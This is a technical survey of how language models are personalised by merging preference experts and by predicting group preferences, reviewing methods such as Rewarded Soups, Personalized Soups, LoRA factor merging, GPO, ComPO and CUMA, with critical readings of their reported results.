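Fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only slightly, so experts fine-tuned from the same model stay close to each other. Independently trained networks can have very different parameters even when they compute the same function, because reordering a layer's hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A layer with n hidden units therefore has n! equivalent orderings. Suppose one network's first hidden unit responds to formal wording and its second to lists, while another network has them in the opposite order. Averaging the networks' parameters blends the two units in each position, so neither resulting unit works as the originals did. Experts fine-tuned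 from one pre-trained model mostly keep its ordering, so units in the same position have similar functions.

Merging still worked when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and image captions, although longer training might be expected to break it by moving the experts further apart. Merging worked less well when the rewards were strongly opposed, which is one of several failures that each have their own cause.

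### Pareto optimality and linear users

The second working hypothesis of Rewarded Soups is that the merges cover the Pareto front, meaning that for every combination of rewards on the front, some λ gives a merged model that achieves it. Linear mode connectivity alone does not imply this, since a merge can beat random switching and still be dominated by a policy that no merge can reach.

This hypothesis implies a lemma that for any user whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, with all weights positive, some merged model is optimal. If another policy dominated a policy that is optimal for the user, it would have a higher weighted sum, which contradicts optimality. The optimal policy is therefore on the Pareto front, and by hypothesis some merged model has the same rewards, so it is also optimal.

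The lemma guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but not that it equals the user's weights. In their captioning experiments, Rame and colleagues found that setting λ to the user's weights was close to optimal, as was choosing λ on separate data. The lemma does not cover a reader who insists on a minimum level of detail, because that preference is not a weighted sum.

### Summaries from LLaMA-7B

To test the second hypothesis, Rame and colleagues compared merged policies with policies trained on weighted sums of the rewards. They started from LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and trained LoRA adapters with PPO to write one-sentence summaries. One reward model scored completeness, and the other scored faithfulness to the source.

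| Summaries of | Merging, area left uncovered | Multi-objective training, area left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Lower is better for these hypervolumes. Merging was about 8% worse on news and about 1% better on Reddit. In both cases the merged models beat random switching between the experts, as the first hypothesis requires. This is a good result for a method that needs two training runs in total.

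The test was also fairly easy. The summaries were only 16 to 32 tokens long, and some broke off mid-sentence. The results were scored by the same reward models used to train the experts, so the experiment shows that merging preserves rewards but not whether readers can get the summary they want. Rame and colleagues also merged four experts for a chat assistant, but all four reward models measured whether an answer was adequate, and they report elsewhere in the paper that merging gains most when the rewards are similar.

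### Personalized Soups and Prompted-MORL

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses six preferences that people might actually state, written as three opposed pairs. An answer should be understandable either to an elementary school pupil or only to a PhD student in the field, either concise or very informative, and either friendly and funny or unfriendly. Each simulated user has one preference from each pair, which makes eight combinations.

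Jang and colleagues started with Tulu-7B, an instruction-following version of LLaMA-7B. For 10,000 prompts, a larger Tulu model wrote pairs of responses to suit a given preference, and GPT-4 chose the one that suited it better. The researchers trained reward models on these choices, and on comparisons with neutral responses and with responses written for the opposite preference. They then trained an expert for each preference with PPO and, for each user, merged the three experts that matched the user's preferences.

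The main competing method, Prompted-MORL, trains a single preference-conditioned policy on all eight combinations of preferences. The prompt states the user's three preferences in words, and the reward for each response is the average of its scores on those preferences.

In this design, no user needs a merge of two opposed experts, such as one for concise answers and one for informative answers. The experiment therefore tests whether merging can combine different qualities, such as simplicity and friendliness, but provides little evidence about trading one quality against its opposite. Some of the combined qualities still partly conflict, for instance when an answer has to be both very informative and suitable for a child.

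Jang and colleagues compared six methods in pairs on 50 open-ended prompts. In each comparison, the judge considered the user's three preferences separately and scored each as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie or −1 for a loss. A positive total counted as a win, a negative total as a loss and zero as a tie, and the win rate excludes ties. GPT-4 judged all 50 prompts for every combination of preferences, and 24 crowdworkers judged a smaller set.

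| Method | Average win rate, GPT-4 as judge (%) | Average win rate, human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.23 | 55.29 |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| Fine-tuning on the responses GPT-4 chose | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| Tulu-7B with the preferences in its prompt | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57 | 46.71 |
| Tulu-7B without the preferences | 44.04 | 42.36 |

Merging ranked first when GPT-4 was the judge, but human judges preferred Prompted-MORL. The human results are a little uncertain, because the raw counts in the paper's appendix give win rates that differ from the reported ones for several pairs of methods. Prompted-MORL still ranks above merging when the averages are recomputed from those counts, at 57.2 to 54.2.

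An average win rate also depends on the other methods in the comparison. In direct comparisons, excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the merged model in 174 of 328 cases, and the crowdworkers preferred it in 67 of 153. If these cases were independent, the 95% margins would be about 5 and 8 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. The real margins are probably wider, because the same prompts recur across combinations.

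GPT-4 and the crowdworkers disagreed, so the results don't show that merging produces better personalised answers than joint training. GPT-4's judgements are also less reliable than the crowdworkers', because GPT-4 supplied the training labels and a method can learn to match its preferences without pleasing people. Both methods learned from GPT-4, however, so this doesn't explain why it favoured merging in particular. The results do support the weaker claim that merging gives answers of roughly similar quality without training on any combination of preferences. That support is limited, because Jang and colleagues chose which version of each trained policy to keep by its reward on the same 50 prompts.

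Both methods beat plain prompting with either judge, although Prompted-MORL led by less than one point with GPT-4 as the judge. But Tulu-7B is a small model from 2023, and a current model may follow three written preferences much better without extra training.

Personalisation also lowered general quality compared with ordinary RLHF. When GPT-4 judged which answer was better overall, ignoring the user's preferences, ordinary RLHF won, and the merged models stayed close to the original Tulu-7B.

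### Adding a preference

Adding a preference requires comparisons for that preference, a reward model and one more training run, but no changes to the existing experts. Jang and colleagues tested this by adding sassy and sarcastic styles, which raised the number of combinations from 8 to 16. They trained two new experts for merging, but retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models won 59.06% of the comparisons without a tie. Human judges might not agree, given the results of the first experiment.

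Jang and colleagues say that the training required grows linearly with the number of preferences for merging, but exponentially for Prompted-MORL. Ten opposed pairs would need 20 experts but have 1,024 combinations. This overstates the case against Prompted-MORL, which takes a single training run and may not need to cover every combination, since the conditioned policy of He and colleagues followed weightings that were missing from its training. The more certain advantage of merging is that a developer can add a preference without altering what the existing experts have learned, and remove one by deleting its adapter. But separate experts suit only preferences that many people share, since one user's feedback is rarely enough to train an expert.

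### Storing fewer parameters

According to Song and Zheng, merging has become a routine part of developing language models, with toolkits that anyone can use. Most merging combines skills such as coding and translation into one fixed model. Personalisation needs a family of merged models, which normally means keeping every expert model.

Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, replace the stored experts with one merged model and a small correction that depends on the user. For a merged matrix W_m, the personalised version is

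W_m + B·(w₁G₁ + … + w_K G_K)·A.

A and B are thin matrices as in LoRA, and each G_k is a small square matrix for one preference. Training samples many weights w and adjusts A, B and the G_k to suit them all. Training uses a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, so it can in principle reach parts of the Pareto front that a weighted sum misses.

They tested the method on image classifiers, where a preference means giving more weight to accuracy on one dataset than on another. For two classifiers, it stored 114.0 million parameters, against 226.7 million for Rewarded Soups, and the simplest version took 0.04 GPU-hours to train. With eight classifiers, one version raised average accuracy from 80.1% to 84.9% when all tasks counted equally. When each task in turn received half the weight, accuracy on that task averaged 85.5%, so most of the gain came from the additional training rather than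 the preference.

Chen and Kwok leave language models to future work, and applying the method to them is not straightforward. That version trains by making the classifiers more confident on unlabelled images, but making a chat model more confident does not necessarily make it suit its user better. The reduction in storage would also matter less, because eight rank-16 LoRA adapters for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contain about 1.05 million numbers, only 6% of the full matrix.

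### Training the experts on mixed rewards

Other work changes what the experts learn. In the bound above, the possible damage grows with the squared distance between the experts, and experts trained on a single reward each are about as far apart as they can be. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains every expert on all the rewards, with a different reward dominant for each expert. With two rewards and a dominant share of 0.7, the first expert trains on 0.7r₁ + 0.3r₂ and the second on 0.3r₁ + 0.7r₂.

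The merge coefficients then have to satisfy

0.7λ₁ + 0.3λ₂ = w₁ and 0.3λ₁ + 0.7λ₂ = w₂.

A user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 correctly gets the first expert unchanged, because that expert was trained on exactly this user's reward. But a user who cares only about the first reward gets coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, which put the merged model outside the line segment between the two experts, where linear mode connectivity gives no guarantee.

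The developer also has to choose the dominant share. Xie and colleagues try 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, train each version for 20% of the usual steps, and keep the one with the largest hypervolume. These trials increase the amount of training by up to 60%. After merging, they move the parameters another 10% to 50% away from the starting model, which could be done after any merging method.

They also compared the method with Rewarded Soups on LLaMA-2 7B, this time using hypervolume, where higher is better. Mixed-reward experts scored 1.24 on helpfulness and harmlessness, against 1.06 for Rewarded Soups, and 1.24 against 1.12 on helpfulness and humour. The gap was widest on Reddit summaries, at 1.12 against 0.61, although Rewards-in-Context scored higher still, at 1.23. These scores came from reward models, and GPT-4 judged one further pair of objectives. No people took part, so the question that Personalized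 Soups left open is still unanswered here.

This scheme produces a better front, but the experts lose some of the independence that made merging attractive. Each expert's training reward includes every objective, so adding an objective changes all the rewards and the developer has to retrain all the experts. LambdaMix, the 2026 method that trains one adapter per objective as part of the mixture, has a similar tradeoff. Its adapters are trained together to work in combination, but nobody can train one alone and add it later.

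## Why a merged model can miss the requested trade-off

Suppose a user wants brevity and detail equally, but the merged model hardly differs from the starting model or clearly favours detail. There are three likely causes. The network's output may be so non-linear in its parameters that no merging coefficients give the right policy. The developer may have averaged the two thin matrices of each LoRA adapter separately, which can erase changes that the experts share. Or suitable coefficients may exist but differ from the user's preference weights. New coefficients fix only the last problem, so it helps to identify the cause first.

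### A target that no merge reaches

If the experts share a reference model and a value of β, each expert's log-probability for a response is log π_ref + r_k/β plus a constant. Averaging these log-probabilities with the user's weights gives the user's target policy, whose log-probability is log π_ref + r_w/β plus a constant. Averaging the experts' parameters gives the same policy only if the network's scores are linear in those parameters. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, note that this holds when training changes only a final linear layer. But adapters usually sit in many layers, and the parameters of one layer multiply the output of another, so the scores are not linear in the parameters.

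Shi and colleagues prove that there may then be no merge that produces the target. Their counterexample has three responses and three rewards, where reward k gives 1 to response k and 0 to the others. The reference model finds all three responses equally likely, and β = 1. The network has two layers, and the score of response k is in effect the product of one parameter from each layer. In expert k, the two parameters for response k are 1 and the rest are 0, which makes the expert optimal for reward k. In a merge, both parameters for response k become λ_k, so its score is λ_k².

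Now suppose a user has weights 0, 1/3 and 2/3. To match the target, the scores must be 0, 1/3 and 2/3, plus any constant t added to all three. The coefficients must then be √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). Their sum is smallest at t = 0, where it is 0 + 0.577 + 0.816 ≈ 1.394. Merge coefficients have to sum to 1, so no merge gives the target.

Using the weights as merging coefficients gives the responses probabilities of 0.272, 0.304 and 0.424, while the target probabilities are 0.230, 0.321 and 0.448. On the KL objective, this merge loses about 13% of the target's gain over the reference model. The proof shows that Rewarded Soups has no general guarantee of containing a user's best policy, but it does not establish how large the loss is in a real language model.

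In this example the merge is mainly too weak, and coefficients of 0, 0.577 and 0.816 would reach the target exactly. Coefficients outside the usual range are riskier in a large network. When Shi and colleagues merged two safety experts with coefficients such as 5 and −4, the model repeated a single word. *Merge and Guide* (2025) defends the negative coefficients that Bone Soups can produce, on the grounds that they come from equations linking rewards to preferences rather than from trial and error. The equations still assume that the network responds linearly, so the developer has to check the output.

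Non-linearity can be detected by comparing the merged model's next-token probabilities with those from averaging the experts' log-probabilities, using the same coefficients and a few dozen prompts. If the two differ a lot, and no other coefficients bring the merged model's rewards close to those of the averaged policy, the merge itself is causing the missed trade-off.

Averaging parameters can also work badly when two models represent the same behaviour in different ways. An attention layer compares tokens through the product of two matrices, Q and K, and reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. Shi and colleagues took two T5-large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality, and reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model. The altered model behaved as before, but merging it with the other gave noticeably worse results. Fine-tuning from a shared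 start is unlikely to reverse whole matrices like this, but in every layer that a LoRA adapter changes, different adapter parameters can similarly produce the same behaviour.

### LoRA factors that cancel

An adapter with a single number in each factor, B = 1 and A = 2, has an update of BA = 2. A second adapter with B = −1 and A = −2 has the same update. Averaging the updates gives 2, as it should, but averaging the factors gives B = 0 and A = 0, so the merged update is 0. This happens because the cross terms, which multiply one adapter's B by the other's A, contribute −1 and cancel the 1 contributed by the adapters' own products.

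Larger adapters can factor the same update in more ways. For any invertible matrix M, the factors BM and M⁻¹A give the same update as B and A, so two experts can make identical changes with factors that look unrelated. Averaging those factors can cancel the changes, while averaging the full updates gives the same result however each one is factored. The sign of factor cancellation is that each expert works well alone, merging their factors makes the model behave more like the starting model, and merging their full updates restores the behaviour.

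In practice the damage is often much smaller than in the example. In *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026) merged six LLaMA-3 8B adapters trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On average, merging full updates kept 74.6% of the separate adapters' accuracy, while merging factors kept 71.9% and scored lower on all six datasets. With eight image classifiers, the averages were almost equal, at 63.8% and 63.7%.

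One reason to average factors is to save storage. Averaging the factors of two rank-8 adapters gives another rank-8 adapter, while the average of their full updates can have rank 16. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalised merging, averages factors in its main experiments. But a developer can keep the exact weighted update by placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking λ₁A₁ on top of λ₂A₂. This produces a larger adapter, but for a handful of preferences it is still small compared with the model.

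*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Geometric Alignment Merging, which aligns the factors before averaging them. The method first writes each adapter's update as U·S·Vᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions of unit length and S holds their strengths. It then rotates each adapter's U and V to match those of a reference adapter as closely as possible (a calculation called orthogonal Procrustes). It also adjusts S to keep the adapter's update unchanged. Finally, it averages U, S and V separately and multiplies the averages. In the one-number example, the rotation reverses the second adapter's signs, so the merged update is 2 again.

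Sun and colleagues measured how much rotation Qwen3-8B adapters needed, on a scale where 0 means none and a random rotation scores about 1. Adapters for reasoning scored 0.514, and adapters for answering questions with a search tool scored about 1.0. They also compared several ways of merging:

| Method | Reasoning, three adapters | Search, four adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5 | 50.7 |
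| Best single adapter | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| Average of full updates, reduced to the original rank | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicting signs | 77.7 | 57.4 |
| Geometric Alignment Merging | 79.3 | 58.0 |

With only two search adapters, TIES did better, scoring 55.5 against 54.8. On one search benchmark, averaging the parts without rotating them scored 36.9, the same as averaging the full updates. Rotating the parts into alignment first raised the score to 38.15. Part of that gain came from a larger update, but rescaling the unaligned version to the same size raised the score to only 37.18.

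All these adapters were trained to give better answers rather than to serve opposed preferences, and the method gave each the same coefficient. When a brevity expert is merged with a detail expert, some cancellation is correct, because the opposed changes should offset each other and leave what both experts favour, which is the balanced answer. Alignment still leaves cross terms between the two adapters, and nothing in the user's weighted reward suggests that these terms will help. The weighted full update is therefore the better default for personalisation until somebody tests alignment on conflicting preferences.

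A merged model can also miss the requested trade-off because a single coefficient scales everything in an adapter. Jeong and colleagues split each update into rank-one directions and show that equal-sized changes along different directions can alter the task losses by very different amounts. Their method, TARA, learns a separate weight for each direction, using a smooth Tchebycheff objective that includes the preference weights. The better of its two versions kept 76.3% of the separate adapters' accuracy on images and 80.3% on language, compared with 63.8% and 74.6% for full-update merging. Despite the higher average on language, accuracy on one dataset fell from 67.3% to 46.8% of the separate adapter's. TARA's preferences are priorities among classification tasks, and its training rewards confident predictions, so a chat assistant would need another objective. Each new preference also requires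 more optimisation, which removes much of the convenience of merging.

### Equal coefficients, unequal shifts

Using the preference weights as merge coefficients is a convention, and it can fail even when the network is perfectly linear. In the three-answer example, suppose the developer trained the detail expert with β = 0.5 instead of 1. Training then adds 0, 3 and 4 to the reference model's scores for the short, balanced and detailed answers, while the brevity expert still adds 2, 1.5 and 0. Equal coefficients give the three answers probabilities of 0.183, 0.319 and 0.498, which clearly favours detail. Coefficients of 2/3 for brevity and 1/3 for detail give 0.336, 0.327 and 0.336, close to the equal-weight target of 0.354, 0.292 and 0.354. Longer training or a reward on a larger scale could bias the merge in a similar way.

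Rame and colleagues found that using reward weights as merging coefficients was close to optimal for image captions. *The Missing Coefficients* reports a less favourable result, also for captions. It estimated reward weights for each simulated user, used them as coefficients, and compared the resulting merge with 42 alternatives: 21 single experts, a uniform merge and 20 random merges. In 125 of 126 cases, the alternative that scored highest on half of the inputs beat the original merge on the other half. The comparison used the estimated rewards, so it doesn't show that users would have preferred the alternatives.

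The best coefficients may also depend on the prompt. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) gives the example of a user who weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally. A harmless question allows a larger helpfulness coefficient, while a risky one needs a larger harmlessness coefficient. In an experiment with one set of preference weights, trying many coefficients on every prompt and keeping the best raised the user's reward by 7.3% on assistant prompts and 19.2% on summaries. A deployed model that uses one set of coefficients per prompt would probably gain less, because it can't try every setting before it answers and because part of the measured gain comes from luck in picking the best of many sampled answers. But *Evolutionary Soups* argues that choosing coefficients for each layer as well as each prompt could gain more.

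### Sweeping the coefficients

A developer can check the convention by varying λ on held-out prompts, which were not used to train or choose the experts. For two experts, the developer merges at λ = 0, 0.1, …, 1, generates several answers per prompt at each setting, and plots the average of each reward against λ. For each reward, a straight line between the two experts' values then shows what random switching between the experts would achieve.

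If every reward falls below its line, this suggests non-linearity or factor cancellation, and repeating the sweep with full updates shows which is responsible. If one reward lies above its line and the others lie below, the first expert probably has too much influence for its coefficient. If the rewards stay on their lines but the desired balance is at λ = 0.3 instead of 0.5, only the coefficients need changing. The developer should choose λ from the plot and confirm it on fresh prompts.

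The results Shi and colleagues report for merging three LLaMA-2 7B experts show the second pattern. The numbers in brackets are for random switching, calculated from the separate experts' scores.

| Coefficients for helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.58 (0.60) | 0.66 (0.81) |
| One third each | 0.49 (0.32) | 0.22 (0.31) | 0.46 (0.60) |
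| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.34 (0.96) | −0.55 (−0.28) | 0.05 (0.19) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.73 (1.43) | −0.92 (−0.71) | −0.23 (−0.13) |

The merged models are more helpful than expected from their coefficients, but less harmless and less funny. Linear mode connectivity, as Rame and colleagues define it, therefore fails for two of the three rewards. A user who weights the rewards equally gets an average reward of 0.39 with equal coefficients and 0.44 with coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The humour expert would score 0.66, but few people who ask for a balance want a model trained only to be funny. The plot should show each reward separately because an average can hide an extreme result.

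With three experts, steps of 0.1 require 66 merged models. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, reduce this to six, one for each expert and one for each equal-weight pair. These are just enough to fit a quadratic function of the coefficients. For two experts, the prediction is

R(λ) ≈ λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + (4R₁₂ − 2R₁ − 2R₂)·λ₁λ₂,

where R₁ and R₂ are the experts' results and R₁₂ is the result of their uniform merge. In the three-answer example, with the linear network and both experts trained at β = 1, this predicts a brevity reward of 1.38 at coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, and the true value is 1.41. SLIM models overall benchmark performance. For personalisation, one would fit a separate function for each reward, then reuse them for every user. A quadratic can't represent a sudden collapse, so a few extra merges are still worth testing.

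### Which adapters merge well

Some adapters lose more performance than others when merged. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) define an adapter's mergeability as its average performance on its own task after merging with randomly chosen others. They took 824 factual questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered wrongly and trained a separate adapter for each on a relevant Wikipedia page. The model then answered 639 of the questions correctly. They merged each of those 639 adapters repeatedly with 50 others and counted how often the merged model still answered correctly.

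The scores varied more than chance would explain. Adapters merged better when the original model already gave the correct answer a probability close to that of its first choice. The size of the update correlated only weakly with mergeability (0.10). The most mergeable adapters kept their answers regardless of how mergeable their partners were, so Rahamim and colleagues consider mergeability mainly a property of the adapter itself.

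They found a similar pattern in 81 adapters for whole language tasks, where higher accuracy before fine-tuning was associated with better results after merging. Part of this may be automatic, because if merging many adapters dilutes each one, the merged model resembles the original and keeps whatever the original could already do. The least mergeable group also had unusually large updates, averaging 1.15 compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the other groups.

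The results suggest that a brevity expert would keep more of its effect after merging than an expert for an unusual style such as sarcasm, because most models can already be brief when asked. This is a guess, since a factual answer is right or wrong while a preference can be met to different degrees, and personalisation typically merges two or three experts rather than 51. The claim that it hardly matters which other experts are in the merge is the least likely to hold for preferences, because a brevity expert and a detail expert push the same answer in opposite directions, whereas a fact about a singer doesn't conflict with one about a politician.

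Rahamim and colleagues also tried giving larger coefficients to adapters for tasks on which the original model was weak. In a test with four tasks, the two weak tasks kept more of their accuracy and the strong ones lost little or nothing. A developer could do the same for a preference that weakens in the merged model, but the coefficients would again have to differ from the user's weights.

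## Adapting to a group from a few of its answers

To merge experts or set preference weights, somebody has to know which rewards matter to the users. Usually nobody knows this for a country, a religious group or an online community, and a developer may only have some members' answers to a survey. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained a small network to predict the rest of a group's preferences from a few such answers.

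### How Group Preference Optimization works

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate, tiny six-layer transformer on survey results from many groups. For each possible answer to each question, the developer records y, the share of the group that chose it. If 60% of a group answer yes and 40% answer no, there are two data points for that question, y = 0.6 and y = 0.4.

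1. Run each question, together with one possible answer, through the language model and average the internal vectors of all its tokens. The result is an embedding x, a list of numbers that represents the question and answer.
2. Pick a training group and split its data at random into context and targets. The transformer receives x and y for the context but only x for the targets. All answers to one question go on the same side of the split.
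3. Let the transformer predict the missing shares, and adjust its parameters to make the true shares more probable.
4. Repeat with other groups and other splits.
5. For a new group, supply a few of its answers as context and read off the predictions for other questions. This step changes no parameters.

If a group has n data points and the first m are the context, the loss is

L(θ) = −E[ Σ_{i=m+1}^{n} log p_θ(y_i | x_i, (x₁,y₁), …, (x_m,y_m)) ],

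where θ stands for the transformer's parameters and the expectation runs over training groups and values of m. Because the context differs every time, the transformer can't just memorise each group's opinions. It has to learn how answers to some questions go together with answers to others. A final step rescales the predictions for each question so that they sum to one.

Transformers normally add position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence, because word order matters in a sentence. The order of survey answers doesn't matter, so GPO drops the encodings, and shuffling the context then doesn't change the predictions. Without positions, however, nothing would link each share to its answer, so Zhao and colleagues join each x and its y into a single token. For the targets, they put a zero in place of y.

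They also prevent the targets from attending to each other. Otherwise the prediction for one question would depend on which other questions the developer asked at the same time. The restriction assumes that, given the context, knowing the answer to one target question doesn't help predict the answer to another. This is unlikely to be strictly true, but Zhao and colleagues tried versions without the assumption and saw no noticeable improvement.

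### Turning predictions into text

GPO predicts preferences but does not itself change the text users get. For that, the developer has to use the predictions to re-rank responses or train the policy. In re-ranking, the language model writes several responses, the GPO transformer compares every pair, and the user gets the response with the highest predicted win rate. This works for a new group immediately, but it can only select from what the language model already tends to write. The developer can instead use the predictions as the reward in PPO, but each group would then need its own training run, which gives up much of the advantage of adapting from a few answers.

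Zhao and colleagues propose both uses but test neither. Their experiments end with predicted survey answers, which are only a few words long, so it is unknown how well the method would judge a full page of text. (Survey answers can also help a developer find a steering vector, which changes the text without a separate predictor.)

### Results on two surveys

The first survey covered 22 US demographic groups and 500 multiple-choice questions, and the second covered 14 countries and 2,554 questions. The embeddings came from Alpaca-7B and Llama 2 13B, both released in 2023. Zhao and colleagues trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the others, using 15 or 20 examples of each new group's answers.

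The US results use an alignment score based on how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. A perfect prediction scores 1. If a group splits 60 to 40 between two answers, predicting an even split scores 0.9, while predicting that everyone gives the majority answer scores 0.6. High scores are therefore easy to get, and the differences between methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

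On average, GPO scored 7.1% higher than the best alternative for the US groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. For the US groups, the best alternative was fine-tuning the language model to read a group's answers in its prompt. In the country experiments, this method took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO.

The US test was easier than it sounds because the groups overlap. Many Republicans are also conservatives, so the training data can include many members of a group that was held out. The groups also answered the same questions, so GPO could learn in training how other groups answered the test questions. The experiments show that GPO can adapt to new groups, but they provide less evidence about how well it handles new questions.

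The comparison with prompting is also out of date. Putting a group's answers in the prompt made the 2023 models less accurate than giving them no information, perhaps because the format was unfamiliar. Current models follow long structured prompts much better, so a prompt with the same 15 answers is worth trying before GPO.

Adding a description of the group made GPO worse. With training on 80% of the US groups, the score fell from 0.946 to 0.926. The small transformer contains no general information about being Hindu or living in the Northeast, and a few training groups can't supply it. A large language model contains such information, although it may be wrong.

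### Conditioning on a community's name

In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) condition the policy only on the name of a community. They collected about 1.37 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. In each pair, the preferred comment appeared later than the other but still received at least twice as many upvotes. The researchers put the subreddit's name before the question, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the preferred comments, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. Unlike GPO, this produces a policy that writes for the group directly.

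GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit. ComPO beat DPO without the subreddit's name in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the topic. When Kumar and colleagues gave the ComPO policy the name of a random subreddit on the same topic, it won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with the same policy given the correct name. The policy had therefore learned something about particular communities, beyond any benefit from having a name in its prompt.

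Human annotators preferred ComPO in 46.5% of comparisons and ordinary DPO in 37.1%. The gap was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while the results for history forums were mixed. The annotators had to guess what the community would upvote, and 42% of them were not even occasional users of the subreddit they judged.

The community's name also adds little information. When Kumar and colleagues trained reward models to pick the more upvoted of two comments, adding the name improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. The policy gained least from the name when the question already revealed the community, as questions often do. The name doesn't help with a community absent from the training data unless the language model already has some information about it. GPO can adapt to such a community from a few of its answers.

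### Routing between adapters

A description can carry over to new groups more easily than a name, because similar groups have similar descriptions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, use one to choose between LoRA adapters. A frozen embedding model turns a profile, such as that of a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand, into a vector e. In each adapted layer, a router combines e with the layer's input h and computes a score for each of eight adapters. It keeps the two with the highest scores and turns those scores into coefficients g₁ and g₂ that sum to one. The layer then computes

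W₀h + g₁B₁A₁h + g₂B₂A₂h.

The router combines full adapter updates in a weighted sum, as in merging, but it learns the coefficients and can vary them by layer or token. During training, profiles with similar preferences come to share adapters without the developer assigning adapters to groups, and a new profile can use the adapters of its nearest neighbours.

With Qwen3-8B, CUMA predicted people's answers to a values survey with 50.6% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and 45.4% for HydraLoRA, which also combines adapters but uses only the text to do so. On profiles left out of training, CUMA reached 48.1% and HydraLoRA 36.2%. Routing by profile explains only part of this advantage, since CUMA still reached 47.1% when the profile was only in the prompt and not used for routing. The method requires personal information that users may not want to give.

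### A group split 60 to 40

All of these methods treat a group as if it had one preference or one distribution of preferences. Suppose the group is the 60 brevity readers and 40 detail readers from the three-answer example. Each reader scores their favourite answer 2, the balanced answer 1.5 and the other 0. The table shows how four policies would serve them.

| Policy | Average score, 60 brevity readers | Average score, 40 detail readers | Average score, whole group |
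|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short answer, the majority's favourite | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Short 60% of the time, detailed 40%, at random | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
| Always the balanced answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Each reader's own favourite | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Matching the group's distribution serves its members worst on average. A reader gets their favourite answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The balanced answer would be the best one to give everybody, but nobody gets it because it is nobody's first choice.

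Giving each reader the kind of answer they prefer also produces 60% short answers and 40% detailed ones. A test that only counts answers across the whole group can't distinguish this policy from the random one, even though this policy satisfies every reader and the random one satisfies about half.

The right target depends on the task. Someone forecasting a survey needs the distribution, while someone writing one notice for the whole group needs the majority's choice or a compromise. A chat assistant talks to one person at a time, so it should serve that person. If the user asks what the group thinks, the assistant should describe the split rather than pick a side at random. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between matching a population's frequencies (distributional pluralism), covering the views people hold (Overton pluralism), and following a stated perspective (steerable pluralism). They treat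 serving an individual as a separate problem.

A developer can reach any of the group-level targets with a method like GPO, depending on how they use its predictions. For example, it might correctly predict a 60–40 split between two answers that the reference model finds equally likely. If the reward is the logarithm of the predicted share, the KL formula gives odds of (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) in favour of the majority answer. At β = 1 the policy matches the group's distribution, but at β = 0.25 it gives the majority answer 84% of the time. Re-ranking by predicted share gives the majority answer whenever both answers are among the candidates. None of these settings reliably gives the other 40% the answer they want unless the developer knows who they are.

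On the values survey, a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Prompting Qwen3-8B with three examples gave 28.1% accuracy, compared with HydraLoRA's 45.4%, but its predicted distributions were closer to the real ones, at a distance of 0.230 compared with 0.279. Sun and colleagues interpret high accuracy with a poor distribution as stereotyping, because the model picks a group's most likely answer and neglects the variation around it. They also treat CUMA's more decisive predictions as an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, which is questionable because a prediction for an evenly divided group should be indecisive.

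### CommunityBench

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model received a written profile of the community and a question with about four possible answers. One task was to pick the most popular answer, and another was to predict how the community's support was distributed among the answers. The table includes the best result on each measure.

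| Model | Picked the most popular answer | Agreement with the community's ranking | Distance from its distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.147 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.141 | 0.131 |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 0.168 | 0.114 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 0.009 | 0.113 |

Random guessing would pick the most popular answer about 25% of the time. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, so even Grok-4's ranking was only loosely related to the community's. DeepSeek-R1's predictions had the smallest distance from the true distributions, but its ranking of the answers by popularity was almost unrelated to the true one. A model could get such a result by spreading its predictions almost evenly, so a small distance doesn't prove that it can predict which answers a community prefers.

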